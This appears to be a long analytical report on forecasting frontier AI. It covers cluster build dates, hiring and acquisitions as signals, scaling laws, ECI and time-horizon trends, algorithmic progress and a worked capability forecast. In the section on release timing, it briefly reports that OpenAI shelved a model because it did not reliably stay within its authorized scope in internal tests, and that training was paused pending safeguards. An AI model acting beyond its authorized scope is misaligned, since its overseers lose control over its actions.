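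Epoch AI also forecast that Colossus 2 would be the most powerful site of 2026, with 1.4 million H100e, and its estimate at the end of November was 1.475 million. Its forecast for Microsoft's Wisconsin campus was less accurate. The first building started in April 2026 rather than March, and Epoch AI now expects the whole campus to be completed in the second quarter of 2028 rather than September 2027.

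The sites that reached 1 GW did so two to four months late, so an estimator could add about that much to similar forecasts and allow for some sites never reaching their planned size. Five cases are too few to support a precise correction, and Epoch AI made both the forecasts and the estimates used to test them. The estimates have some independent support from Cleanview's satellite analysis, which also has New Carlisle passing 1 GW in March 2026, and from SpaceX's share-sale filing, which gives chip counts and power for Colossus 2. Epoch AI (2025) summarized its study of build times as "2 years or less" for gigawatt sites, but only Colossus 2 met that. New Carlisle took about 25 months and Abilene about 29.

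At the start of 2026, SemiAnalysis ranked Google's clusters around Omaha, Nebraska, and Columbus, Ohio, at the top and New Carlisle fourth, while Epoch AI expected New Carlisle to be the first to reach 1 GW. The rankings differ partly because SemiAnalysis combines campuses that a fast network joins for training. That can't explain the whole difference, because Epoch AI's figures for Google's sites at Omaha, Papillion and Council Bluffs add up to about 237,000 H100e at that time, half of New Carlisle's 471,000. SemiAnalysis also counts ordinary cloud computing, and it estimated that only about 500 MW of the gigawatt around Columbus served AI. SemiAnalysis's list is more useful for judging where Google could split a run between campuses, and Epoch AI's is more useful for dating a run at a single site.

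Reports of power "secured" are poor evidence of when a run could begin. In September 2025 SemiAnalysis said xAI had 200 MW running at Colossus 2 and enough power secured to deploy more than 1 GW that quarter, according to Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed*. Epoch AI's images from that month showed cooling for 200 MW, but Epoch dates the first running chips to October. It estimates that the site's IT power didn't pass 1 GW until November 2026.

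### When releases do not follow the hardware

Developers can release several models from one pre-training run. Between August 2025 and March 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4. When Brockman called GPT-5.5 a new base, he implied that at least some of those five shared an older one. An analyst who assumed a new pre-training run for each release would have looked for five large runs in seven months. GPT-5.6 Sol followed GPT-5.5 by only 11 weeks, so it was probably a further post-trained version of GPT-5.5, though OpenAI could have pre-trained a separate model at another site in the meantime.

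A developer can also hold back a run when the chips are ready. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company held its largest planned reinforcement-learning run until August 28. This was separate from the two-week pause in reinforcement learning for models close to deployment. Astra reached its first customers six days after the large run started, so most of that run probably went into a later model. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI also paused other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models in late September, and said it would resume training only when confident in additional safeguards.

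The hardware again gives only the earliest date for the next model. Jensen Huang expects OpenAI to train it on 400,000 GPUs, about as many as all eight buildings at Abilene hold. If the last building opened on November 1, 2026 and the run started at once, 60 to 180 days of pre-training and 21 to 105 days of further work would put the release between late January and mid-August 2027. Any remaining pause, or giving some of the chips to other work, would push both dates back.

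Even a trained model may not come out on schedule or stay available afterward. On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a US export-control directive suspended both, though more than 200 companies kept access. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported on September 28 that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. A forecaster who had correctly dated the cluster and the training run would still have expected a public model in October.

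## What hiring and acquisitions add

Satellite images, permits and contracts can show that a cluster exists and roughly when it started running, but not what its owner does with it. Hiring and acquisitions give some indication. A developer that wants to design its own chips needs chip engineers, and one that plans more reinforcement learning needs people to build the practice tasks. Outsiders can often see a developer advertising for these people, hiring them from competitors or buying the companies they work for.

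### Job advertisements

Epoch AI has published two systematic studies of AI developers' job advertisements. The first, *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026), covers the open roles at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind in early March 2026. Sales and related jobs were the largest category at OpenAI and Anthropic. In a year, their share of openings had grown from 18% to 28% at OpenAI and from 17% to 31% at Anthropic. Research made up only 7% of OpenAI's openings and 12% of Anthropic's.

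Anthropic's accounts suggest that it was putting a growing share of its compute into developing models, even as it needed more people to sell them. Sales hiring at the two companies therefore doesn't necessarily mean that they were moving chips from research to serving customers.

*Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles* shows how a similar count can mislead. The newsletter article found only seven research ads at OpenAI, which had ten named research teams. It offered three explanations: the teams were full, OpenAI was recruiting privately, or the company had finished its research phase and was turning the results into products. The author favored the last because OpenAI had 31 openings for product engineers. Any slowdown in OpenAI's research did not last. According to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026), its researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than at any time since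 it began keeping track in January 2025.

Job ads are more useful when they name a technology. In March 2026 OpenAI had 21 openings for work on its own chips, and Anthropic had none. Broadcom's chief executive later said the company was increasing shipments of custom chips for OpenAI, so new OpenAI sites may not all hold Nvidia hardware. Anthropic was also hiring people to build environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks, and OpenAI was hiring for a team working on synthetic reinforcement learning. These ads suggested that post-training would use more compute. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement-learning run did start in late August, but the ads did not indicate its date or size.

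The second study, Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*, covers DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai, ByteDance and Alibaba in June 2026. In one ad, ByteDance sought an engineer to speed up its inference software on Nvidia chips, so it evidently still uses them for inference. In another, it gave priority to applicants who know Huawei's Ascend chips or those of Cambricon, also a Chinese chipmaker. Neither ad shows how many chips of each kind ByteDance has. Epoch AI's best guess is that Chinese developers often run finished models on domestic chips but rarely pre-train large models on them.

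Job ads can also help analysts find data centers. DeepSeek advertised a data center role in Inner Mongolia, the region where Huawei has its Horinger campus. That gives a satellite analyst a place to search, though the ad doesn't establish that DeepSeek uses Huawei's campus.

Job ads are often mistaken for a count of staff or a complete list of projects. Denain and Hutcheson point out that one ad can lead to one hire, ten or none, and that a team with 20 openings may be large or may not exist yet. A project without ads may already have all the people it needs. The reason for a role can also be misread. Anthropic has advertised for experts in dangerous fields, which could look like a plan to build dangerous abilities. The company told Axios (*Help wanted*, 2026) that it hires such people to test its models and strengthen its defenses before release.

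A single snapshot of job ads also can't show whether an opening is new. Epoch AI now keeps a daily archive of Anthropic's and OpenAI's ads, listed in its *Leading AI companies*, so researchers can see when a team starts recruiting and when its ads disappear.

### Headcount and compute per researcher

Headcounts come from occasional company statements and press reports. Epoch AI notes that the latest staff figures for OpenAI and Anthropic are older than the latest revenue figures. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI*, a forum post, estimates that the number of employees grows each year by a factor of 2 at OpenAI, 2.4 at Anthropic and 1.4 at Google DeepMind.

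Set against the size of the fleet, these figures give a rough indicator:

Compute per employee = fleet in H100e ÷ number of employees

Pasricha, in *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*, put OpenAI's staff at 770, apparently in late 2023. OpenAI's fleet was then about 103,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), or 134 per employee. If the staff doubled each year, OpenAI had about 3,080 employees at the end of 2025, when its fleet was 1.74 million H100e. That is 565 per employee, about four times the late-2023 figure. Compute per researcher was higher than compute per employee, and it probably grew faster because most of OpenAI's openings were outside research.

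A rising ratio of compute to researchers means a developer is adding chips faster than people. It doesn't show whether the extra chips go to more experiments, larger ones, a bigger final run or customers. The ratio is also a poor way to compare developers. In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that having "basically the most compute per researcher" was a strategic advantage that helped attract the best people, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). Epoch AI estimates that Meta's AI lab had about 57% as much compute as OpenAI at the end of that year. If Meta had fewer than 57% as many researchers, it would have had the higher ratio but far less compute to put into one run.

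### When agents do the research

Headcount matters less if AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with some independence) do more of the research. In one scenario in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, 100-person companies could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000 people, according to The Decoder.

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reported that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. Anthropic estimates that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, meaning that Claude can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. That share was less than 1% in February. OpenAI measured 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work in its research organization in mid-August.

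These numbers aren't comparable, probably because the companies count agents differently. If Anthropic's 30,000 agents ran day and night, they worked about 5 million hours a week. Even 10,000 employees working 40 hours each would supply only 400,000, so Anthropic would have more than 12 hours of agent work for each human hour, four times OpenAI's ratio. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that there is no standard method for such measurements and that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work.

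Agents also use chips. In mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 of agent time a day at customer prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. At $1.70 per H100e-hour, $600 would rent about 15 H100e for a day and $7,000 about 170. Actual chip use is probably lower, because customer prices normally include a profit. Even so, if the fleet has several hundred H100e per employee, the heaviest users could be taking a noticeable share of research compute.

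According to OpenAI's figures, people still make the decisions that outsiders most want to anticipate. Over the previous six months, people stepped in at least once during more than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning, and staff still decided whether to scale up a model. Total headcount is therefore becoming a weaker sign of research capacity, but who joins the small group that plans the training runs can still matter a great deal.

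Staff behavior can occasionally help date a model. Willison (2026) noticed in an OpenAI chart that daily agent spending by the company's median researcher rose from roughly $150 in July to about $600 in late August. He guessed that employees had gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. The timing fits OpenAI's mathematical results from an internal version on August 1. But Epoch AI estimated that researchers' agent spending was already doubling roughly every month. A more expensive model would also raise spending even if usage stayed the same. OpenAI published the chart three days after Astra's release, so no one could have used it to forecast the release.

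### Meta's new laboratory

Moves between companies tend to attract attention because some AI researchers are well known. SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm with a database of more than 650 million professionals, found that Anthropic retained 80% of its staff. Fortune (2025) reported that engineers at OpenAI and DeepMind were more likely to leave for Anthropic than Anthropic's engineers were to move the other way. Anthropic's spending on compute has since grown faster than OpenAI's, but this doesn't show that the recruits caused the growth, because people may prefer to join a company that is already doing well. Rivals also use strict non-compete agreements, so someone who has announced a move may not start work for months.

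Meta's recruitment in 2025 is a better test because its outcome is known. After its Llama 4 models were poorly received, Meta paid $14.3 billion in June for 49% of Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI, and made Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, its chief AI officer. Wang and Zuckerberg then recruited for a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs, with pay packages that reportedly reached hundreds of millions of dollars. *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* counted at least 16 scientists and engineers hired from other companies, ten of them from OpenAI. The hires included Google's Jack Rae, a technical lead for pre-training, and a Google speech-recognition specialist.

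In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, the lab's first model. An observer in July 2025 could have predicted that Meta would pre-train a new model, since that is the most likely reason to hire a pre-training lead. Zuckerberg also mentioned a "parallel approach to model development" in his memo announcing the lab, according to eWeek's *Meta’s New Superintelligence Division*. Hiring a speech specialist fits too, since Muse Spark accepts speech as well as text and images, but many models did by then. The hires gave no indication that Meta, known for models anyone could download, would limit this one to its own products and a few partners.

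The release date was harder to predict. Meta wrote that it had rebuilt its pre-training methods over the previous nine months, which puts the start around July 2025, when the new team was arriving. The hires therefore gave a good starting date, but no one outside could have known that the work would take nine months. Reorganizations didn't help either. *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (Kahn, 2026) reported that many people interpreted Meta's creation of a separate applied AI group in March 2026 as Zuckerberg hedging his bets. Anyone who took it as a sign that the lab was far from a release would have been wrong, because Meta released Muse Spark a month later.

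Predictions about scale were the least accurate. In July 2025 SemiAnalysis expected the growth of Meta's training compute to rival OpenAI's and said Meta was becoming extremely rich in GPUs per researcher. Meta described the lab's first model, Muse Spark, as "small and fast by design" and meant it to validate the new methods before training larger models. The forecast may still prove right for those models, but it was a poor guide to Muse Spark. Outsiders can't calculate the size of the run because Meta disclosed neither the model's parameter count nor its architecture, as *Life After Llama* notes.

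Meta's one statement about Muse Spark's training compute was that its new methods could match Llama 4 Maverick, its previous model, with less than a tenth of the compute. Meta obtained this figure by training a series of small models, fitting a curve to their results and comparing the FLOP needed to reach the same performance. The figure measures only the methods' efficiency, so Muse Spark itself could have used more or less compute than Maverick.

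### Buying companies

You can't infer much about training from the price of an acquisition. Meta paid $14.3 billion for its stake in Scale AI, which would have built about 0.4 GW of data center capacity at $38 billion per gigawatt, but the deal included no data centers. The obvious interpretation was that Meta needed better training data, which fits its later claim to have improved data curation. Wang and members of his team also joined Meta, so the deal was partly a way to hire them.

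Meta also agreed to buy a venture capital firm, a deal that had even less to do with computing. Axios' *These AI experts are getting offered boatloads of cash by Zuckerberg* (2025) reports that Meta hired Daniel Gross, the chief executive of the AI start-up Safe Superintelligence, after failing to buy the start-up. Gross had founded the venture capital firm with Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub, and Meta agreed to the purchase before the two joined. An analyst who counted every deal as an investment in model development would have wrongly included this one.

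The combination of SpaceX and xAI shows why it is risky to infer how chips are used from who owns them. SpaceX rented Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, both in Memphis, to Anthropic, a competitor. Nobody could have inferred this from the merger, and an observer might have assumed that all of xAI's Memphis sites would train its model, Grok. The coding company Cursor also uses Colossus 2, which suggests work on coding models but doesn't show whether Cursor trains models there or serves its customers.

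### Direction, timing and scale

These cases support using staff evidence to judge the direction of a developer's work, such as a new base model, more reinforcement learning or a different type of chip. They support using it a little for timing, because a team can't start work before it exists, and hardly at all for estimating the size of a run.

Hiring can still affect one input to the fleet estimate, the lab's share of its parent's chips. For the end of 2025, Epoch AI assigned about 52% of Meta's 1.72 million running H100e to the AI lab and added about 90,000 for rented chips, which gives a fleet of about 1 million. But Epoch AI thinks Meta may have shifted compute towards frontier AI after promising its recruits "industry-leading levels of compute". If the share were 70%, the estimate would be about 1.29 million H100e, which is about 30% higher but well inside Epoch AI's original interval.

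Developers can also reassign chips much faster than they can hire people. After OpenAI restricted work on Astra on August 7, 2026, the GPUs allocated to Astra-class models in the reinforcement-learning work it analyzed fell by 59.2% in a week. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop. The other models must therefore have had about 2.9 times Astra's allocation beforehand, so Astra's share fell from about a quarter to about a tenth while the total hardly changed.

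## Converting training compute into a capability forecast

An estimate of a run's size and date doesn't show what the finished model will be able to do. Forecasters have good experimental evidence on how compute affects a model's ability to predict text, but much weaker evidence on how better text prediction turns into skills such as writing software.

### Scaling laws

Pre-training teaches a model to predict the next token of a text. Developers measure its errors with the loss, the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. At a loss of 2.4, the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 9%.

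In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that loss falls smoothly as a power of the compute used in training. The usual form of this scaling law is:

Loss = floor + constant × FLOP^(−exponent)

More compute can't push the loss below the floor, because text is partly unpredictable. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues put the floor at 1.9 for their data and measured an exponent of 0.093 on small modern models. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found an exponent of 0.154 in 2022, using different data and a different tokenizer.

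If a model has a loss of 2.4, which is 0.5 above the floor, ten times the compute multiplies that 0.5 by 10^(−0.093), or 0.81, and the loss falls to 2.30. With Hoffmann's exponent, the multiplier is 0.70 and the loss falls to 2.25. Halving the distance to the floor would take about 1,700 times the compute at the lower exponent and 90 times at the higher one.

With the same data and methods, the nearly fourfold increase in compute from Grok-3 to the middle estimate for Astra would shrink the gap between the model's loss and the irreducible loss by only 11% to 18%.

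Kaplan's team recommended putting most extra compute into a larger model, while Hoffmann's team found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. Under Hoffmann's rule, a developer with 100 times the compute should use 10 times the parameters and 10 times the tokens. Later researchers traced Kaplan's result partly to the small size of the models his team tested. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that switching to Hoffmann's rule made training about 3.7 times as efficient at the compute budgets typical of notable models in 2023.

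A lower loss doesn't translate directly into a skill, because the loss is an average over every token in the test text. Most tokens have nothing to do with any given skill, so an ability can improve a great deal while the average barely changes. Long tasks also magnify small improvements. A model that gets each step of a 50-step proof right 95% of the time will complete about 8% of such proofs, but at 99% it will complete about 61%. Post-training can change what a model does for its users without making pre-training more efficient. Losses are also comparable only on the same text, and developers train and test on different data.

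### Benchmark scores and S-shaped curves

Many forecasters plot benchmark scores directly against the logarithm of training compute, without predicting the loss first. The points usually follow a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that stays near zero while the benchmark is too hard, rises steeply, and flattens near the maximum score. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) cites David Owen's *How Predictable is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* (2024) for this pattern and for its main weakness, that scores are especially hard to forecast before they reach the steep part. If the best models score 1% and 2% on a new benchmark, the steep rise could begin with the next doubling of compute or only after a hundredfold increase.

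The curves fit moderately well. When Epoch AI used such curves in reverse, to estimate compute from benchmark scores, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Ho and colleagues fitted sigmoids to benchmark scores using a general capability score in place of compute. Their curves explained 71% of the variation in benchmark scores on average for benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% for those with more than 40.

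The steepness of the curve differs between benchmarks, so the same improvement in a model can raise its score much more on one test than on another. Epoch AI compares ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, with WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning tasks. It rates the two as equally difficult. When a model rises from 140 to 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), its expected score goes from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI but only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML.

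Reinforcement learning has its own scaling curve. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits a sigmoid to the share of tasks a model passes, which approaches a ceiling as compute grows. The fits leave out about the first 1,500 GPU-hours, when training is erratic. An estimator who knows a run's FLOP still needs to know its ceiling, because a run near the ceiling gains almost nothing from more chips.

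### The Epoch Capabilities Index against compute

A single benchmark is useful for a few years at most before models reach its maximum. Ho and colleagues, whose method Epoch AI adapted for the ECI, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale. They estimated each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty together. Because they used no information about compute or release dates, they could test whether capability rises with compute. It does, roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of training FLOP:

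Capability = k × ln(FLOP) + b

Here k is the gain from more compute, and b stands for the quality of the algorithms and data. To measure k, Ho and colleagues compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same recipe. They had enough data for only three such families, with four models each. They found a k of 0.18 for LLaMA, 0.20 for LLaMA 2 and 0.12 for LLaMA 3.1, an average of 0.168.

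Using this in a forecast requires converting the raw units into ECI points. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In raw units, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81 and GPT-5 scored 2.65, so 0.84 units equal 20 points, or about 24 points per unit. If Epoch AI's anchor is instead the October 2024 version, which scored 1.97, a unit is worth about 29 points. The conversion may also be off because 2.65 is GPT-5's score at the high-effort setting, while Epoch AI used the medium setting as its anchor when it launched the index, according to *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

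At 24 points per unit, ten times the training compute adds about 9 ECI points, or 7 to 11 depending on which family's k is used. The conversion also roughly matches observed progress. Ho and colleagues found that the best models improved by 0.55 units a year, which converts to 13 to 16 points. GPT-5 scores 150 and Astra, released 13 months later, scores 166, a rise of about 15 points a year.

### Time horizons

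METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures capability in human working time, which is easier to picture. It estimates how long a professional engineer would need for each of 228 software tasks. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds in half its attempts. METR found that the horizons of the best models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, link this trend to compute. They assume that a model's horizon depends on its training compute and the quality of its algorithms, and that algorithms improve faster when researchers have more compute for experiments. If training and experiment compute grow in step, horizons and compute must grow in proportion:

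Future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth)

These are exponential growth rates, so if compute grew at half its past rate, horizons would double every 14 months instead of every seven.

The theory predicts a straight line between the logarithms of compute and horizon for models that share a recipe. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 families, and one common slope explained 91% of the variation left after allowing for differences between families and benchmarks. The line flattened for the largest models, perhaps because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same amount of text. Adjusting for this raised the share explained to 95%. With their slope of 0.454, ten times the compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long.

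OpenAI's spending projections from 2025 imply slower growth in compute from about 2028. With that slowdown, the formula predicts that models will complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033 instead of 2029. For 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Both delays would be longer if returns to compute diminish at larger scales, as the flattening might suggest.

The forecast by Whitfill and colleagues depends heavily on their assumption that compute limits research. If AI systems could speed up research without extra chips, horizons could keep growing while compute slowed. Halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by 50% in their model, and still by 45% when they add human researchers. Their test is also thin because it covers only two model families, and they estimated Qwen's horizons from benchmark scores and measured Llama's less carefully than METR normally does.

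We can check this slope against the ECI. Ho and colleagues found that the logarithm of the horizon rises linearly with capability, and their fit explains 85% of the variation. Their line implies one doubling for every 4.5 to 5.5 ECI points, and Epoch AI's *FAQ* gives about 5 points at the index's launch. By this method, ten times the compute makes the horizon about 4.2 times as long, well above the 2.8 of Whitfill and colleagues. If we instead use the k from the LLaMA 3.1 family, we also get 2.8. Both results therefore depend on which small group of models the researchers used to measure the effect of compute.

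*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalyzes METR's data with different statistical models and questions how useful time horizons are as a measure. At best, a time horizon describes a model's ability on one set of software tasks.

### Effective compute

Two runs of the same size a year apart don't produce equally capable models, because developers improve their algorithms and data in between. Forecasters allow for this by converting the improvement into compute:

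Effective compute = training FLOP × efficiency gain since a reference date

If better methods let a developer reach last year's capability with a sixth of the compute, a 1e27 FLOP run today has an effective compute of 6e27 FLOP by last year's standard. Forecasters usually call the yearly gain algorithmic progress, though it includes gains from better data.

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy estimated that OpenAI's GPT-2 cost around $100,000 to train in 2019. Five years later he trained an equivalent model for about $700, as Jaime Sevilla, Epoch AI's director, recounts in Filan's interview *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI*. In this small case, the cost fell by a factor of about 2.7 a year, partly because hardware got cheaper.

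Estimates of algorithmic progress for the field as a whole range from less than 2 times a year to 60 times. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* gives the lowest, which covers progress with the amount of data and the model's size held fixed. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) produced the widely used figure of 3 times a year. The highest is from a Machine Intelligence Research Institute post, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, compared most of these estimates and gave his own best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026).

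| Source | Yearly gain | Range | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6 times | – | Progress at fixed data and model size |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 times | – | Known innovations, 2012–2023 |
| Epoch AI's 2024 study | 3 times | 1.5–64 | Pre-training, 2012–2023 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5 times | 2–37 | Progress implied by time horizons |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 times | 1–50 | Models at the frontier of capability |
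| Epoch AI (Ho's best guess) | 10 times | 2–50 | All training, including post-training |
| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* | 16–60 times | 2–200 | Reaching a level that another model has already reached |

### Why the rates differ

The largest gap is between progress at the frontier and catching up. For each score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, the catch-up study estimated how quickly the smallest training run that could reach it shrank between 2023 and 2025. The median across scores was a factor of 16 a year, and a weighted average gave a factor of 57, which the author rounds to 60.

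Catching up is easier than leading, because followers know that the goal is reachable and can learn from the leader's model. In distillation, for example, a developer trains a small model on a larger one's outputs. DistilBERT, an early case, kept 97% of the original model's abilities with 3% of its training compute. Distillation doesn't help the leading developer, which has no stronger model to learn from.

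The method is also sensitive to single models. Grok-3 was the first model in the data to reach a score of 45. About a week later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with less than a tenth of Grok-3's estimated compute. Algorithms did not improve more than tenfold in that week, but the pair helped produce an estimated improvement rate of 30,000 times a year for that level. After a commenter objected, a rerun without Grok-3 and the largest Llama 3.1 lowered the weighted average from 57 to 44 and left the median at 16. The overall estimate for catching up is about 20 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

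The estimates also cover different stages of training. The figure of 3 times a year covers only pre-training and ends in 2023, before reasoning models. Ho's guess of 10 times a year includes post-training, for which little public data exists.

The estimate of 6 times a year depends on k. A lower k means that more compute adds less capability, so better algorithms must explain more of the observed improvement. The k from LLaMA 2 gives 4 times a year and the lower k from LLaMA 3.1 gives 20, with intervals that together run from 1 to 50. Ho and colleagues couldn't explain why LLaMA 3.1 differed and trusted it less than the other two.

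A deeper problem is that the gain from an algorithm can depend on the size of the run. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models of two designs, the Transformer, which nearly all current language models use, and the older LSTM. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extended to the compute budgets of 2023, their results give a total efficiency gain of 3,360 times since 2012. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from two changes, the move to Transformers and the switch from Kaplan's to Hoffmann's way of allocating compute. The gains from other improvements were similar at every scale and small in total.

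If they are right, the measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on the baseline. They calculate that a series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts Transformers would show 63% progress a year when compared with LSTMs, but none when compared with ordinary Transformers, because the advantage over those would stay constant at twofold. A slowdown in compute would also slow the measured gains from algorithms, so it would be wrong to treat the two as independent.

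The evidence for this is indirect. The experiments used at most about 1e18 FLOP, so the result for 2023 requires extending the curves by several orders of magnitude. The study also took its figure for better data from earlier work, and Ho thinks better data explains much of the progress. He points out that a tenfold gain each year would make training DeepSeek-V3 a million times as efficient as training GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, although the two designs don't look that different. Carefully filtered text and synthetic data written by other models could explain part of that gain.

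### Compute spent on answers

Reasoning models use extra compute to answer each question, and estimates of the training run don't include it. Epoch AI researchers have estimated that the first reasoning models gained as much on some benchmarks as they would have from ten times the pre-training compute. By the conversion above, that is about 9 ECI points.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 50 on the Artificial Analysis index with reasoning on and 41 with it off, with the same training compute. The extra computing used for reasoning also shifts costs from training the model to running it. Alibaba trained Qwen3-30B-A3B with about a tenth of the compute of its earlier Qwen2.5-72B, and the newer model scored higher. But it cost more to use, because it wrote many more tokens per answer at a similar price per token.

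A forecast should therefore state how much compute the model may use while answering. If a forecaster predicts a score for a quick reply and then compares it with the developer's best result at maximum effort, they could blame the training estimate for an error caused by the difference in effort.

### A worked forecast

Suppose an estimator puts a new model's training compute at 1e27 FLOP, give or take a factor of 3. The comparison model came out a year earlier, used 1e26 FLOP and scored 150 on the ECI. That score is GPT-5's, but the compute is an illustrative round number because OpenAI hasn't disclosed GPT-5's training compute.

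Multiplying k by the size of a unit, 0.168 × 24, gives about 4.0 ECI points for each unit of the natural logarithm of effective compute:

ECI = earlier ECI + 4.0 × [ln(FLOP ÷ earlier FLOP) + years × ln(yearly algorithmic gain)]

The new run uses ten times as much compute, which adds 4.0 × ln(10), or 9.2 points. If algorithms improved 6-fold over the year, they add another 4.0 × ln(6), or 7.2 points. The forecast is 150 + 9.2 + 7.2, or about 166. The table repeats the calculation for the other rates and for both ends of the compute range.

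| Yearly algorithmic gain | Run of 3.3e26 FLOP | Run of 1e27 FLOP | Run of 3e27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 159 | 164 | 168 |
| 6 times | 162 | 166 | 171 |
| 16 times | 166 | 170 | 175 |
| 60 times | 171 | 176 | 180 |

The forecasts range from 159 to 180, a spread of 21 points, which is more than the best models gained in the 13 months between GPT-5 and Astra. The middle forecast happens to equal Astra's actual score, but a different choice for the earlier model's compute would have changed it.

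A threefold error in the estimated size of the run, in either direction, moves the forecast by 4.4 points, a range of about 9 points. Changing the assumed rate of algorithmic progress from 3 to 60 times a year moves it by 12 points. However, the bottom two rows use rates for catching up, which don't belong in a forecast for a frontier model, so they mostly show the effect of picking the wrong kind of estimate. The low rate in the top row leaves out post-training and is probably too pessimistic.

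It is also a mistake to take the rate from one study and k from another, because errors in the two partly cancel when both come from the same study. LLaMA 3.1's k gives a rate of 20 times a year. Combined with the average k, that rate would add 12 points, but with its own k Ho and colleagues found a gain of 0.40 raw units, or 9.5 points. They estimate that if training compute stayed the same, capability would rise by 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, or 2 to 12 points, with a central value of 0.3 units.

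Algorithmic progress is therefore narrowly the largest source of error in this example. If the reference model were six months old, the error from algorithms would be about 5 points wide and the size of the run would be a larger source of error. If it were two years old, the error from algorithms would be about 19 points wide. Assuming the errors in compute and algorithms are independent, the one-year forecast is roughly 166 plus or minus 6 or 7 points.

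There are also several smaller sources of error. Choosing the highest k instead of the lowest changes the gain from ten times the compute by about 4 points. Using 29 ECI points per raw unit instead of 24 would raise the forecast by another 4. Using a real reference model adds uncertainty too. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ECI is exactly 130 because Epoch AI fixed it there, but Amodei's remark about its cost is consistent with anything from 1.4e25 to 7.1e25 FLOP. That range alone makes the forecast about 6 points wider. Using Epoch AI's central compute estimate instead would make the forecast circular, because that estimate comes from benchmark scores.

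### Trends and single models

The evidence for forecasting capability from compute is strongest across many models and several years. In 2024 Sevilla called a model's scale, measured by training compute, one of the best predictors of its performance. Whitfill and colleagues found that from 2018 to 2025, OpenAI's total research and development compute grew at nearly the same rate as its models' time horizons.

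Such trends can't show how much of the progress compute caused, because algorithms, data and spending all improved over the same years. In February 2026 Ho wrote that models had become more capable over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and suspected that better data was the reason. Whitfill and colleagues could reply that developers kept increasing their total research compute and used it to run the experiments that produced better methods. On that view, a developer's total research compute predicts its progress better than the size of its latest training run.

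Compute is a much weaker guide to the capability of a single model. GPT-5 scored 0.56 raw units (about 13 ECI points) above GPT-4.5, despite a smaller final training run. An overall score can also hide large differences between skills. Ho and colleagues' method underpredicted Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on the coding test SWE-bench Verified and overpredicted the score of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. On GeoBench, which tests image understanding, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that Anthropic optimizes more for coding and Google for images. Estimates of training FLOP can't reveal such choices.

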